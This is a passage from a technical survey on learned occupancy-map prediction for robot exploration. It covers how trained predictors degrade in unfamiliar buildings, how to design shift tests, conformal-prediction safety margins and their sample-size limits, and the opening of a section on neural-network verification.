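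If the training set has no warehouses, the prior probability of a warehouse is zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. A neural network does not compute these probabilities explicitly, but it has the same limitation. It fills the unknown cells with the familiar patterns that best fit the observed cells, and the result looks like a plausible building.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied this behaviour in a world model trained on 200 simulated control tasks and tested on ten new ones. The model compresses each camera image into a short code, then rebuilds the image from that code. When the model was given a maze that was not in its training data, the rebuilt image could show the robot and the goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from the training set. This happened even though the whole maze was visible in the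 input, and before the model had predicted anything about the future.

The rebuilt images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 38.3 decibels (dB) on tasks from the training set and 17.3 dB on new tasks. Each 10 dB drop means a tenfold increase in squared pixel error, so the error was more than 100 times larger on new tasks. The model performed worst where it had little data, such as near the edges of the area that the training runs had covered.

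Two results from the same work suggest that the cause is missing training data, not the network's design. Four image compressors that other groups had trained on far larger datasets scored almost the same on both sets of tasks; the best scored 36.5 dB on the first and 36.6 dB on the second. When Hansen and Wang trained their own model further on 50 recorded runs from each new task, its score on those tasks rose to between 34.7 and 37.1 dB, depending on who or what had controlled the runs.

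Better images did not always lead to better control. Training on extra runs in which the controller sent no commands raised the image score to 34.7 dB but lowered the task score from 0.28 to 0.16, compared with 0.12 for random actions. Training instead on runs that people had controlled raised the task score to 0.36. Each figure comes from only three attempts per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Extra maps from a new building would probably help a map predictor most if they came from the places where the robot will have to make decisions.

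The analogy with maps is limited because MapEx and similar systems keep observed cells unchanged, so they cannot replace a wall that the robot has already measured. In the unobserved region, however, a map predictor has less information than the world model had, since the maze was visible. Broad training can teach a network to reproduce any visible maze, but it cannot determine what is behind a closed door.

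### Campus plans and maps from real robots

The scores by Aladum and Ahmed measure the effect directly on indoor occupancy grids, because the KTH plans resemble MapEx's training data and the robot-built maps come from elsewhere. These are their results for a sensor range of 5 m:

| Test maps | Method | IoU | ROC-AUC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH plans | MAPLE (untrained) | 0.153 | 0.638 | 0.078 |
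| KTH plans | MapEx | 0.189 | 0.696 | 0.069 |
| KTH plans | IG-Hector | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.081 |
| Real-robot maps | MAPLE (untrained) | 0.190 | 0.636 | 0.156 |
| Real-robot maps | MapEx | 0.127 | 0.671 | 0.165 |
| Real-robot maps | IG-Hector | 0.145 | 0.658 | 0.192 |

MapEx's IoU fell from 0.189 to 0.127, but that drop alone does not show that unfamiliar buildings caused it, because the two groups of maps differ in ways that change everyone's score. Occupied cells are probably about twice as common in the real-robot maps, judging by the Brier scores. That alone makes overlap easier to get. If a share π of the cells is occupied and a predictor marks a random share a of them, its expected IoU is about

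πa / (π + a − πa).

With π and a both at 5%, this gives an IoU of 0.026, and with both at 10% it gives 0.053. The Brier score, where lower is better, gets worse over the same change. A predictor that gives every cell the correct average probability π scores π(1 − π), which rises from 0.048 to 0.09. IoU also depends on wall thickness. If a wall is predicted one cell out of place, it scores 0 if it is one cell thick and 0.5 if it is three cells thick.

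MAPLE is a useful control because it is untrained, so the rise in its IoU from 0.153 to 0.190 between the two groups must come from the maps. MapEx ran on the same maps, so comparing it with MAPLE removes much of the difference in difficulty. MapEx's IoU was 1.24 times MAPLE's on the KTH plans but only 0.67 times MAPLE's on the real-robot maps. IG-Hector's ratio to MAPLE fell in the same way, from 1.37 to 0.76. At ranges of 10 and 20 m, MapEx was also slightly ahead of MAPLE on the KTH plans and clearly behind on the real-robot maps.

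The control is imperfect because MAPLE measures the thickness of the observed walls and draws its predicted walls to match, while a trained network may keep drawing walls as thick as those in its training plans. Some of MapEx's loss could therefore come from wall thickness rather than unfamiliar layouts. However, the real-robot maps include Intel Lab and FR101, whose shapes should put MAPLE at a disadvantage.

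MapEx lost less on the other scores. It still had the best ROC-AUC and log-likelihood on the real-robot maps, although its lead over MAPLE in ROC-AUC shrank from 0.058 to 0.035. ROC-AUC can stay high while IoU collapses because, of the two, only IoU depends on the 0.5 threshold. For example, a network might give wall cells 0.6 and floor cells 0.2 on familiar maps, but 0.4 and 0.1 on unfamiliar ones. Its ROC-AUC would be perfect in both cases, but its IoU would drop from 1 to 0. If something like this happened to MapEx, recalibrating it on a few maps of the new kind might recover part of the loss, but nobody has tested this on these maps.

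*FreeOcc* (2026) reports that trained predictors also got worse in a related task, building labelled three-dimensional occupancy maps from camera images. It tested predictors trained on ScanNet, a collection of scanned rooms, on scenes from another collection, Replica, without further training, and compared them with a training-free method. Some of the loss may come from the new object labels, a problem that does not arise in maps with only free and occupied cells.

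### Transfer tests with new maps and sensors

A trained predictor can be visibly wrong in a new building and still help the robot. *CogniPlan* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a small layout predictor trained on 3,000 computer-generated maps, divided equally into rooms, tunnels and open ground. The predictor also takes the layout type as an input, so it can complete the same partial map several times, each time assuming a different type or a mixture. A second network, trained by trial and error on another 6,000 generated maps, receives the average of these completions and chooses where the robot goes next.

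*CogniPlan* then tested its system on ten KTH plans, with two starting points on each and no further training. Some predictions clearly differed from the true plans. MapEx, which had been trained on KTH data, explored faster up to about 80% coverage. It then slowed, and *CogniPlan* was ahead of all the other methods beyond 90%. MapEx probably slowed partly because it tends to leave small corners for last, so the test compares the two planners as well as the two predictors.

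The poor predictions may have done little harm because the second network was trained to plan with predictions that are often wrong, whereas an ordinary planner may trust them completely. Wang and colleagues tested a conventional coverage planner that treated predictions as true on 150 generated maps of the same three types as in training. Its routes averaged 372 units, compared with 361 for the nearest-frontier rule and 306 for *CogniPlan*, so overconfident planning led to longer routes even without a change of building type.

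The same system, again without retraining, explored a simulated 130 m by 100 m building with long corridors and lobbies, which was very different from its training maps. It drove 999 m on average over five runs, 13% less than the best conventional planner tested. On a real robot, it took about six minutes to explore a cluttered 30 m by 10 m laboratory with people moving about, but no other planner ran there for comparison.

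Sharma, Chen and Tokekar (2023), in *ProxMaP*, tested how a predictor trained in simulated rooms performs on scans of real buildings. The predictor fills in a 5 m square of the map in front of a robot with a depth camera. They trained it on living rooms from the AI2-THOR simulator, then tested it on ten other AI2-THOR rooms and on about 5,000 maps from HM3D, a collection of building scans. *ProxMaP* classifies each cell as free, unknown or occupied. They also trained versions of the same network that output one probability per cell, using either a squared or a logarithmic penalty. The table gives each percentage for the AI2-THOR rooms first and for HM3D second.

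| Version | F1, occupied cells | Precision, occupied cells | Accuracy, all scored cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProxMaP* (three classes) | 76.1 → 74.1 | 88.1 → 84.2 | 92.4 → 87.5 |
| One probability, squared penalty | 67.1 → 56.3 | 60.3 → 44.5 | 90.9 → 90.1 |
| One probability, logarithmic penalty | 65.1 → 49.9 | 57.5 → 37.0 | 90.9 → 90.8 |

*ProxMaP* lost only two points of F1 between the simulated rooms and the scanned ones, while the version with the logarithmic penalty lost fifteen. That version still found about as many of the real obstacles, but for each obstacle cell it marked correctly, it marked 1.7 wrongly in the scanned rooms, up from 0.7 in the simulated ones. Nearly all the additional errors were therefore cells wrongly marked as occupied. Its accuracy hardly changed, so judged by accuracy alone it would appear to have transferred best, even though it was the worst version.

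Sharma and colleagues attribute the small loss to predicting only nearby space. They argue that a network trained to predict the whole room, including the part behind the robot, memorises room layouts, whereas one that predicts nearby space learns the shapes of obstacles. This is plausible, but the test does not establish it, because every version predicted the same nearby square. The test does show that the type of output and penalty can matter a great deal in unfamiliar environments. The scored cells also appear to include some that the camera had already observed, which would make every loss look smaller.

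### Changing the sensor range

Changing the sensor is another kind of shift, which Ericson and Jensfelt tested with their line-segment wall predictor. Their standard model predicts walls in a 15 m square and uses a sensor range of 4.5 m. They doubled the range to 9 m and again measured the median error in the number of cells a frontier would reveal. They repeated the test with a second model that predicts a 30 m square at a quarter of the resolution.

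| Predicted area | Median error, 4.5 m range | Median error, 9 m range | Overestimates, 4.5 m | Overestimates, 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m × 15 m | 236 cells | 1,475 cells | 66.5% | 80.1% |
| 30 m × 30 m | 276 cells | 796 cells | 58.7% | 66.0% |

Some of this growth is unavoidable because doubling the range quadruples the area a scan can cover, so an equally skilled model could make up to four times the error. The 30 m model's error grew by a factor of 2.9, within that limit, but the 15 m model's grew by a factor of 6.3. The longer range often reaches beyond the 15 m square, where the model predicts no walls, so the simulated beams continue unobstructed. It is worth checking before deployment that the predicted area extends at least one full sensor range beyond any frontier the planner will score.

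The final check used a scan of a real office, made with a smartphone app that reconstructs walls, windows and furniture. A lidar was then simulated inside the reconstructed walls, without the furniture. The model correctly predicted a corridor outside the room and another room next to it, but placed that second room halfway along the corridor instead of at its end. This was a single example, and leaving out the furniture removed one of the main difficulties of a real building.

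### Predicted maps on a walking robot

Achey and colleagues ran their diffusion model on a four-legged robot in two indoor areas excluded from training, a long hallway with a turn and a square of four hallways. The training data came from about an hour of mapping in several buildings. They scored the maps with the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better), which compares the statistical features of generated maps with those of fully observed ones.

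Around the robot, merging several predictions into the map improved the distance from 36.0 to 29.2 in the first area and from 30.3 to 21.0 in the second. At frontiers, it improved from 116.9 to 30.1 and from 150.6 to 34.5. Inserting a single prediction at the frontiers improved the distance much less, to 104.2 and 133.4, presumably because merging averages out unlikely layouts.

The predictions also solved practical problems. The robot's lidar cannot detect the floor close to its feet, so at start-up the map has a hole around the robot and the planner cannot find a path out. The model filled the hole with floor, which let the robot set off without help. At a narrow corner, the robot took 21.1 s on average with predictions at the frontier and 26.0 s without predictions, and one of the runs without predictions failed. Next to a glass railing, which the lidar cannot detect, the model correctly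 predicted no floor beyond the edge. If a rule had filled every gap with floor instead, the planner could have chosen a path over the edge.

Predictions gave mixed results when the robot explored whole areas. In the square of hallways, predictions around the robot cut the average time to reach 95% coverage from 106 s to 82 s. The times for the first area are unusable because the reported averages exceed the longest reported runs. When the robot predicted space at the frontiers, it never finished exploring either area. The planner could not distinguish predicted cells from observed ones, so it treated the area as finished while parts of it were still unseen. This would have happened even if every predicted cell had been right.

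Both areas were ordinary indoor hallways, which the training buildings probably also contained. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model works in new places of a familiar kind, but weak evidence that it works in factories or homes.

### How to design a shift test

The trained networks lost their advantage on the real-robot maps in the MAPLE study. Those maps differ from the KTH plans in building type, wall thickness, clutter and mapping errors all at once, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. A better test needs a matrix to measure the loss and a series of controlled changes to find its cause.

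The matrix has one row for each set of training buildings and one column for each set of test buildings. The IoU values in this example are invented.

| Trained on | Tested on offices | Tested on hospitals | Tested on warehouses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Hospitals | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Warehouses | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Nothing (untrained method) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

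The scores within a column are comparable, because they come from the same buildings. The untrained method needs only one row, since its score does not depend on any training set, and that row supplies the baseline for every cell above it. The share of the benefit of training that carries over to a new kind of building is

(transferred score − untrained score) / (score when trained on that kind − untrained score).

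In hospitals, the office-trained network achieves (0.19 − 0.17) / (0.23 − 0.17), or about a third, of the improvement over the untrained method that a hospital-trained network achieves. In warehouses the fraction is (0.13 − 0.19) / (0.30 − 0.19), or about −0.5, so an operator there would do better with the untrained method. This fraction can't be calculated for the MAPLE study, which lacks the score of a network trained on the target buildings. Without that score, we can't tell whether the real-robot maps are hard for every trained network or only for those trained on other buildings. The training sets should also be the same size, because otherwise a low score could come from having too little data rather than from training on the wrong buildings.

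To find what degrades the predictions, the researcher copies one set of held-out plans six times and makes a single change to each copy. The changes are closing half the doors, adding scanned furniture, curving the walls, enlarging the rooms, shortening the lidar range and adding drift to the robot's position. With the original plans, this gives seven conditions, whereas testing every combination of changes would take 64. Every method, including the untrained one, completes the same partial maps in each condition.

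The changes may also interact. For example, a short sensor range hides the corridor that would hint at a room, and a closed door hides the room itself. An eighth condition, which applies all six changes at once, tests for this. If the separate changes reduce the network's lead over the untrained method by 0.04 in total and the combination reduces it by 0.10, the changes amplify each other's effects.

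Prediction scores at different sensor ranges are hard to compare because the range changes which cells are unknown. A shorter range leaves many unknown cells close to the observed walls, where prediction is easiest. This may be why MapEx's cell scores on the KTH plans were slightly better at 5 m than at 20 m. Scoring only cells that are unknown at both ranges removes this effect.

Results for each condition should list false free and false occupied rates separately. Each condition should also include a closed-loop run, since *CogniPlan* explored well with visibly wrong predictions and the walking robot stalled with realistic ones. A final series of tests can measure how much new data the network needs to adapt, by training it further on 5, 10 and 20 buildings of the new kind and testing it on others of that kind. If ten buildings are enough to close the gap, mapping them first may be better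 than accepting the detours that an unadapted predictor would cause. The extra training must exclude the test buildings and any buildings set aside for a statistical guarantee, which holds only if those set-aside buildings represent the ones where the robot will work.

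## Statistical guarantees from calibration buildings

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to widen a model's outputs until they contain the truth at a chosen rate. A map predictor's output is widened by marking more space as occupied, so the guarantee limits errors in which occupied space is labeled free. The method needs only the network's outputs and is valid even for a poor network, although a poor network ends up with far more free floor marked as occupied.

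### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The split version uses some buildings to train the predictor and others, the calibration buildings, only to determine how much to enlarge the occupied space it predicts. The researcher freezes the trained predictor and picks one number that sets this enlargement. The number can be a margin, which thickens every predicted wall by the same distance, or a probability threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, for example, adds all cells with a 20% to 50% predicted chance of being occupied.

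Next, the researcher finds the smallest enlargement that covers every true obstacle in each calibration building. With a margin, this is the largest distance from any truly occupied cell to the nearest predicted one. With a threshold, it depends on the lowest probability that the predictor gave to any truly occupied cell. The result is one score per building, and a higher score means a worse prediction. The researcher sorts the K scores and takes the one at position

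k = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where δ is the acceptable share of new buildings with a missed obstacle and the brackets mean rounding up. The robot then uses that enlargement in every new building.

Suppose nine buildings need margins of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1 m. For an error rate of 20%, k is 8 and the margin is 0.6 m. For an error rate of 10%, k is 9 and the margin is 1.1 m. With 400 buildings and an error rate of 10%, k is 401 × 0.9 = 360.9 rounded up to 361, so the margin is the 361st smallest score.

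*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof, which is a counting argument. If the new building comes from the same source as the 400 calibration buildings, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The margin is too small only if the new score lands in places 362 to 401, which has a probability of 40/401, or just under 10%. The argument uses only the ranking, so it holds for any error distribution and any network.

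### How many buildings a guarantee needs

In the example with nine buildings, an error rate of 5% would require the tenth smallest of nine scores, which does not exist. The rule then returns an infinite margin. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which applies the method to moving objects, handles this case by treating the whole plane as possibly occupied. To get a finite margin, k must be no larger than K, which means

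K ≥ (1 − δ) / δ.

An error rate of 0.1% therefore needs at least 0.999 / 0.001 = 999 buildings. With 998, the rule would require the 999th smallest score, which does not exist. Even with all 149 distinct KTH plans available for calibration, the lowest possible error rate would be 1/150, or 0.67%. With only the 30 or so plans outside MapEx's training set, it would be about 3%.

These minimum numbers of buildings give a weaker guarantee than they seem to. The 10% failure rate is an average over both the new building and the draw of calibration buildings. An operator calibrates only once and may by chance draw only easy buildings, in which case the true failure rate could exceed 10%. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the true success rate for a fixed calibration set, provided the scores have no ties. With 400 buildings and the 361st-smallest score as the threshold, the true success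 rate averages 90% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so about one calibration set in twenty gives a rate below roughly 87.5%.

To be 95% confident that the error rate for one particular calibration set is at most 10%, the researcher picks a higher score in the ranking, about the 371st instead of the 361st. Guaranteeing a low error rate takes more buildings. If the margin is the largest of K scores, the chance that the true error rate still exceeds δ is (1 − δ)^K, which is 37% for 999 buildings and δ = 0.1%.

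| Error rate | Fewest buildings, on average over calibration sets | Fewest buildings, with 95% confidence in one set |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The 1% and 0.1% values in the last column are the same as for a test without failures because the arithmetic is the same. Conformal prediction still needs many buildings, but it produces a usable margin even from a predictor that makes mistakes.

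### Why the unit is the building

The counting argument fails when calibrating on individual cells, because cells from one building are not interchangeable with cells from another. As with repeated test runs, errors within one building tend to occur together, so the 40 million cells in 400 buildings of 100,000 cells each provide roughly 400 independent pieces of evidence about the next building.

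A per-cell guarantee would also be too weak for navigation. If it allowed 0.1% of cells to be missed obstacles, a floor of 100,000 cells could have 100 of them, enough to form a 10 m wall in predicted free space if cells are 0.1 m wide. A per-building guarantee with a 10% error rate means that, on average, at least nine in ten new buildings contain no missed obstacles.

The remaining buildings have no such protection. The 10% applies to the choice of building rather than to each run, so a robot permanently installed in one of them will meet the same missed obstacle every day. The failures can also cluster by building type. If a tenth of the buildings are hospitals, the margin could fail in every hospital and nowhere else without violating the guarantee.

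A single margin for the whole map is too conservative near observed walls, where predictions are better. Lindemann and colleagues describe dividing each error by an estimate of its likely size, then calibrating the ratio. The estimate could come from how much an ensemble's predictions disagree. If the calibrated ratio is 1.5, a wall with an expected error of 0.1 m gets a margin of 0.15 m, and a more distant one with an expected error of 0.8 m gets 1.2 m. Poor estimates make the margins larger than necessary but do not invalidate the guarantee.

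### Perceive with Confidence

A robot's own decisions determine what it sees, a difficulty that ordinary prediction does not have. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this closed-loop distribution shift. Suppose a researcher computes a margin from a robot's recorded views of the calibration rooms. The margin makes every obstacle look larger, so the robot takes different paths and sees the furniture from angles missing from the recordings. The margin is then no longer valid for the robot that uses it.

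They solved this by making the score independent of the route. Their robot uses 3DETR, an existing network that draws three-dimensional boxes around objects in a depth scan. For each calibration room, they ran 3DETR from 2,000 sampled robot positions and found the smallest amount by which the predicted boxes must be enlarged to contain every visible object at every position. A planner can then choose any route through those positions without invalidating the guarantee. The calibration set had 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m by 8 m with one to five chairs.

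The target was an error rate of 15%, with 99% confidence that it holds for the particular calibration set used. This requires about the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st, and it gave a margin of 0.75 m. As the robot moves, its software marks an area as occupied only if the inflated boxes from every view so far include it. This shrinks the inflated areas within a few steps, and it is safe when the guarantee holds because each view's boxes contain all the visible obstacles, so their overlap does too. The planner stays inside the known free space and avoids states from which a collision is inevitable, so the share of rooms with a collision is also at most 15%.

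Dixit and colleagues compared their system with uncalibrated 3DETR, a retrained 3DETR, and a conformal baseline that averages the error over positions instead of using the worst error. The baseline's margin was only 0.05 m, since 3DETR does well from most positions. But a robot takes many views in a run, and if 2% of views miss an obstacle, the chance of at least one miss in 30 independent views is 45%. The overlap rule makes this worse, because one view that misses a chair removes it from the map.

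The systems ran in 100 new simulated rooms, and the test was repeated with a planner that put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance to the goal.

| Calibration | Weight on distance to goal | Rooms with a missed obstacle | Rooms with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average over positions | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst position | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position | 10 | 2% | 0% |

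Changing the planner cut the baseline's collision rate from 14% to 2%, even though the baseline missed obstacles more often. Its safety therefore depended on a setting unrelated to perception. The worst-case method stayed far below its 15% limit with both planners, which also shows how conservative it is. It accounts for 2,000 positions, of which the robot visits only a few, and it reached the goal slightly less often than the baselines.

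The hardware test ran a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot through 30 arrangements of real chairs. With the 0.73 m margin calibrated in simulation, the robot was safe in 90% of the trials. The averaging baseline, with a margin of 0.02 m, missed an obstacle in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The comparison is convincing, but three failures in 30 trials are compatible with a true failure rate from about 2% to 27%. The real rooms also had four to eight chairs, more than most of the calibration rooms, so the formal guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

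Dixit and colleagues also tried to shrink the margin by using some of the 400 rooms to retrain 3DETR. Intersection over union treats a missed part of an obstacle and an extra piece of box alike, so they trained with a penalty that weights missed parts most heavily.

| Rooms for retraining | Rooms for calibration | Margin | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0.68 m | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 m | 94% |
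| 300 | 100 | 0.93 m | 76% |

Retraining improves the boxes but leaves fewer rooms for calibration. With only 100 calibration rooms, 99% confidence requires using about the 94th smallest score, so the margin depends on the few worst rooms.

A margin of this size can block narrow indoor passages. The narrowest passages in the hardware test were about 1.8 m wide, and inflating the chairs on both sides left the robot a gap of about 0.4 m. The same inflation on both sides of a 0.9 m doorway would close it unless later views shrank the boxes.

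### From visible chairs to unseen rooms

The experiments used bounding boxes, and the guarantee covered only objects visible from the robot's position. The planner treated all hidden space as unknown and avoided it. An appendix extends the method to scene-completion networks, which give every point in space a probability of being occupied, including hidden points. Calibration then finds a probability threshold instead of a box margin, and the same proof applies. Dixit and colleagues did not test this version.

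For a map predictor, the score would have to include walls that no sensor has reached, and ambiguity about those walls would force the map to block many real corridors. Suppose a floor has 20 closed doors, and each has an independent 5% chance of opening onto a shallow cupboard instead of a corridor. A map that shows a corridor behind every door is right about all 20 on only 36% of such floors (0.95^20). To be right on 90% of them, it can show corridors behind at most two doors (0.95^2 is just over 0.90) and must block the other 18. A predictor with perfectly calibrated probabilities would face the same limit.

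MapEx probably makes a few completely confident mistakes, which could do even more harm. If more than a tenth of the calibration buildings contained even one true wall cell with a predicted probability of 0, a 10% error rate would require a threshold of 0, which would block every unknown cell. A margin could work better for such a predictor because it depends on the distance to the nearest predicted wall, not on the network's confidence.

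*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a whole map instead of single views. The map gives each cell a probability for every label, such as person, car, tree or free space. An environment's score is one minus the lowest probability given to the true label of any measured cell, across all time steps and sampled paths. In a new environment, each measured cell keeps every label that passes the calibrated threshold, and the planner uses the largest distance required by any of those labels. If a cell could be a tree (keep 0.5 m away) or a person (4 m), the robot keeps 4 m away. When this leaves no route, the robot explores to narrow down the labels.

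The guarantee covers only cells with at least one measurement, so it does not extend to the contents of an unobserved room. The planner treats cells beyond the sensor's range as free and limits each step to less than that range so that the robot does not enter them before observing them.

The calibration set had 50 simulated outdoor environments with 10 paths in each, and the test set had 61 others. The mapping success rate below is the share of environments in which every measured cell kept its true label throughout.

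| Planner | Target | Mapping success | Mission success | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Map probabilities taken at face value | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Most likely label only | None | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

The map's own probabilities were badly overconfident. Sets built from them that should have contained every true label in 90% of environments did so in 42%. The conformal sets came close to their targets, and the result at the 95% target is within the chance variation of 61 tests. At the 90% target, paths were 47% longer than those planned with only the most likely label. Sundarsingh and colleagues also drove a real robot with targets up to 99%, but a finite threshold at 99% needs at least 99 calibration environments, so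 50 are too few.

### Calibrating inside one building with several robots

A robot can also calibrate on its own measurements in the building where it works, so it does not need data from hundreds of other buildings. It predicts the occupancy of points it has measured but not used for fitting, and ranks its errors. However, consecutive scans show nearly the same walls, and the robot moves from one kind of area to another, so the measurements are not exchangeable and the true error rate can exceed the target.

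*Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees* addresses this problem by combining evidence from several robots to restore the target rate. For each point on a shared grid, a robot tests the labels "free" and "occupied" and sends its neighbours an e-value for each, a number that is large when its data contradict the label. By definition, the e-value of the true label averages at most 1, so it reaches 1/α with a probability of at most α. The average of several robots' e-values has the same property, even when their data are correlated. The robots therefore reject a label when their average e-value reaches 1/α.

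Averaging could dilute the evidence from a single well-placed robot. Suppose five robots share results and α is 20%, so they need an average of 5 to reject a label. If each robot calibrates to a 20% error rate, a robot that rejects a label sends a 5, and with four zeros from the others the average is 1. The method therefore calibrates each robot to 4%. A robot that rejects a label then sends a 25, which brings the average to 5, so the team can reject the label even if only one robot has seen the place.

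One simulation used five robots in a 30 m by 20 m workspace, with a coverage target of 80%. Coverage is the share of test points where the combined map was right or undecided. An undecided point counts as correct because the answer "free or occupied" always contains the truth. When all robots could communicate, coverage was 97.6%, and the map decided 84.8% of the points. When each robot could exchange results with just two others, coverage was 99.0%, but the map decided only 43.6% of the points. A planner that has to avoid undecided cells would then lose more than half the map.

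This guarantee applies to each query point on average, not to the map as a whole, which is a weakness of any per-cell guarantee. It also assumes that each robot's measured error rate on held-out data is a true upper limit, which requires conditions to change slowly along the robot's path. Where no robot has measured anything within 1 m, the method returns both labels, so, like the semantic maps, it cannot support a prediction about a room that no robot has entered.

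### When new buildings differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees require new data that resemble the calibration data. When Sundarsingh and colleagues varied the number and position of the trees and changed the lighting, mapping success fell from 90.2% to 80.3%, against a target of 90%. If the true rate had still been 90%, a result that low would occur only about 2% of the time. Mission success fell less, from 96.7% to 93.4%, because many labelling errors did not affect the route. Researchers have proposed several fixes, each relying on a different assumption.

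Reweighting gives more influence to calibration buildings that resemble the new ones. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), each score's weight is proportional to how much more common its input is in the new setting than in the calibration set. Suppose 320 of the 400 calibration buildings are offices and 80 are hospitals, but 80% of the buildings where the robot will work are hospitals and 20% are offices. Each hospital then gets a weight of 4 and each office 0.25. If 16 hospitals and no offices need a margin above 1 m, those hospitals make up 4% of the unweighted set, and the ordinary rule gives a margin below 1 m. With the weights, they make up 16% of the total weight, so the margin rises above 1 m.

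Weighting reduces the effective sample size, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. A common formula for the effective size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here that gives 400² / 1,300, so the 400 weighted buildings provide about as much information as 123 equally weighted ones. If the calibration set contains no hospitals, weighting cannot help.

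*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that reweighting also requires the relation between input and answer to stay the same. For a map predictor, a given partial map must have the same distribution of unobserved layouts in the calibration and deployment buildings. The warehouse aisle that looks like an office corridor breaks this condition. Reweighting can correct for having too few hospitals in the calibration set, but not for a new kind of building whose observed part looks familiar. Standard reweighting also assumes that the new data do not depend on the calibration data. A robot that plans with calibrated margins violates this assumption, because the margins affect where it goes and what it observes. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends reweighting to this kind of feedback.

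*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) applies a related idea to errors in a robot's predicted motion. It calibrates with data from other environments that look similar in the robot's camera images, so it needs no calibration data from the new environment. The method still relies on similar-looking environments producing similar errors.

Robust conformal prediction assumes a limit on how much the new setting can differ from the calibration setting. If the probability of any event differs by at most 5 percentage points between the two, a researcher who wants a 10% error rate calibrates for 5%, which means using the 381st smallest of 400 scores instead of the 361st. If the limit is 10 points or more, the researcher would have to calibrate for a 0% error rate, and the whole unobserved region is treated as blocked. Lindemann and colleagues also warn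 that large shifts can make the margin infinite.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *When Environments Shift* that the limit cannot be known without prior knowledge of the new setting. They estimate it from a few recordings made there, or from similar settings if no such recordings exist. To keep the remaining shift small, they also generate artificial calibration data that matches a quantity the robot can observe, such as traffic density. In simulations of a vehicle passing two moving obstacles, the ordinary method often led to safety violations in shifted environments when the vehicle could not replan. The robust versions met their 90% target in all ten environments.

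Dixit and colleagues' worst case over positions assumes that obstacles stand still, so it does not cover the shift that occurs when people react to the robot. If a robot drives faster, pedestrians may step aside or stop, and the earlier calibration no longer describes their behavior. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, recalibrate after each round of driving and add a margin for the next change in the robot's plan. Their method needs a known limit on how strongly people respond and an initial plan that is already safe.

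Online adjustment needs no assumption about how the setting changes. After each prediction, the robot checks whether its margin was large enough and updates the error rate it calibrates for:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where δ is the target, γ is a step size, and eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate by 4.5 points and a success raises it by 0.5, so nine successes offset one miss. An exploring robot can make these checks because it eventually observes many of the cells it predicted.

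However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average. A robot whose predictions are right along 90 stretches of straight corridor and wrong at 10 blind corners meets its 10% target, even though it needs the predictions most at the corners. The feedback also arrives after the robot has acted, so the first miss in a new building can cause a collision. If the rate starts at 10% and the predictions miss three times in a row, the rate falls to −3.5%. The margin then becomes infinite, and all unobserved space stays blocked for the next eight steps, as if the robot had no predictor.

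## What formal verification of the network can and cannot prove

A conformal margin becomes less reliable the more the next building differs from the calibration buildings. Neural-network verification doesn't need calibration buildings. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the output has the property for every input in the set. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. A proof covers inputs that nobody has tested, but it concerns only the network's arithmetic and does not show whether the building matches the prediction.

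### Bounding the output of a small network

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a network with two inputs, four hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂)

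c = ReLU(4a − 2b), d = ReLU(2a + b)

output = −2c + d

The input x₁ ranges from −2 to 2, and x₂ from −1 to 3. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network. The sum 2x₁ + x₂ lies between −5 and 7, so a lies between 0 and 7. Similarly, b lies between 0 and 18, c between 0 and 28, and d between 0 and 32. The output therefore lies between −2 × 28 + 0 = −56 and −2 × 0 + 32 = 32.

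These bounds are correct but wide, since the exact range is −33 to about 18.9. The lower bound combines c = 28 with d = 0, which cannot happen, because c reaches 28 only when a = 7 and b = 0, and then d = 14.

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds because it keeps track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. It encloses each bent ReLU between two straight lines. For a neuron whose sum z runs from −5 to 7, the ReLU never rises above 0.583z + 2.92 and never falls below 0. Working backwards from the output with such lines gives

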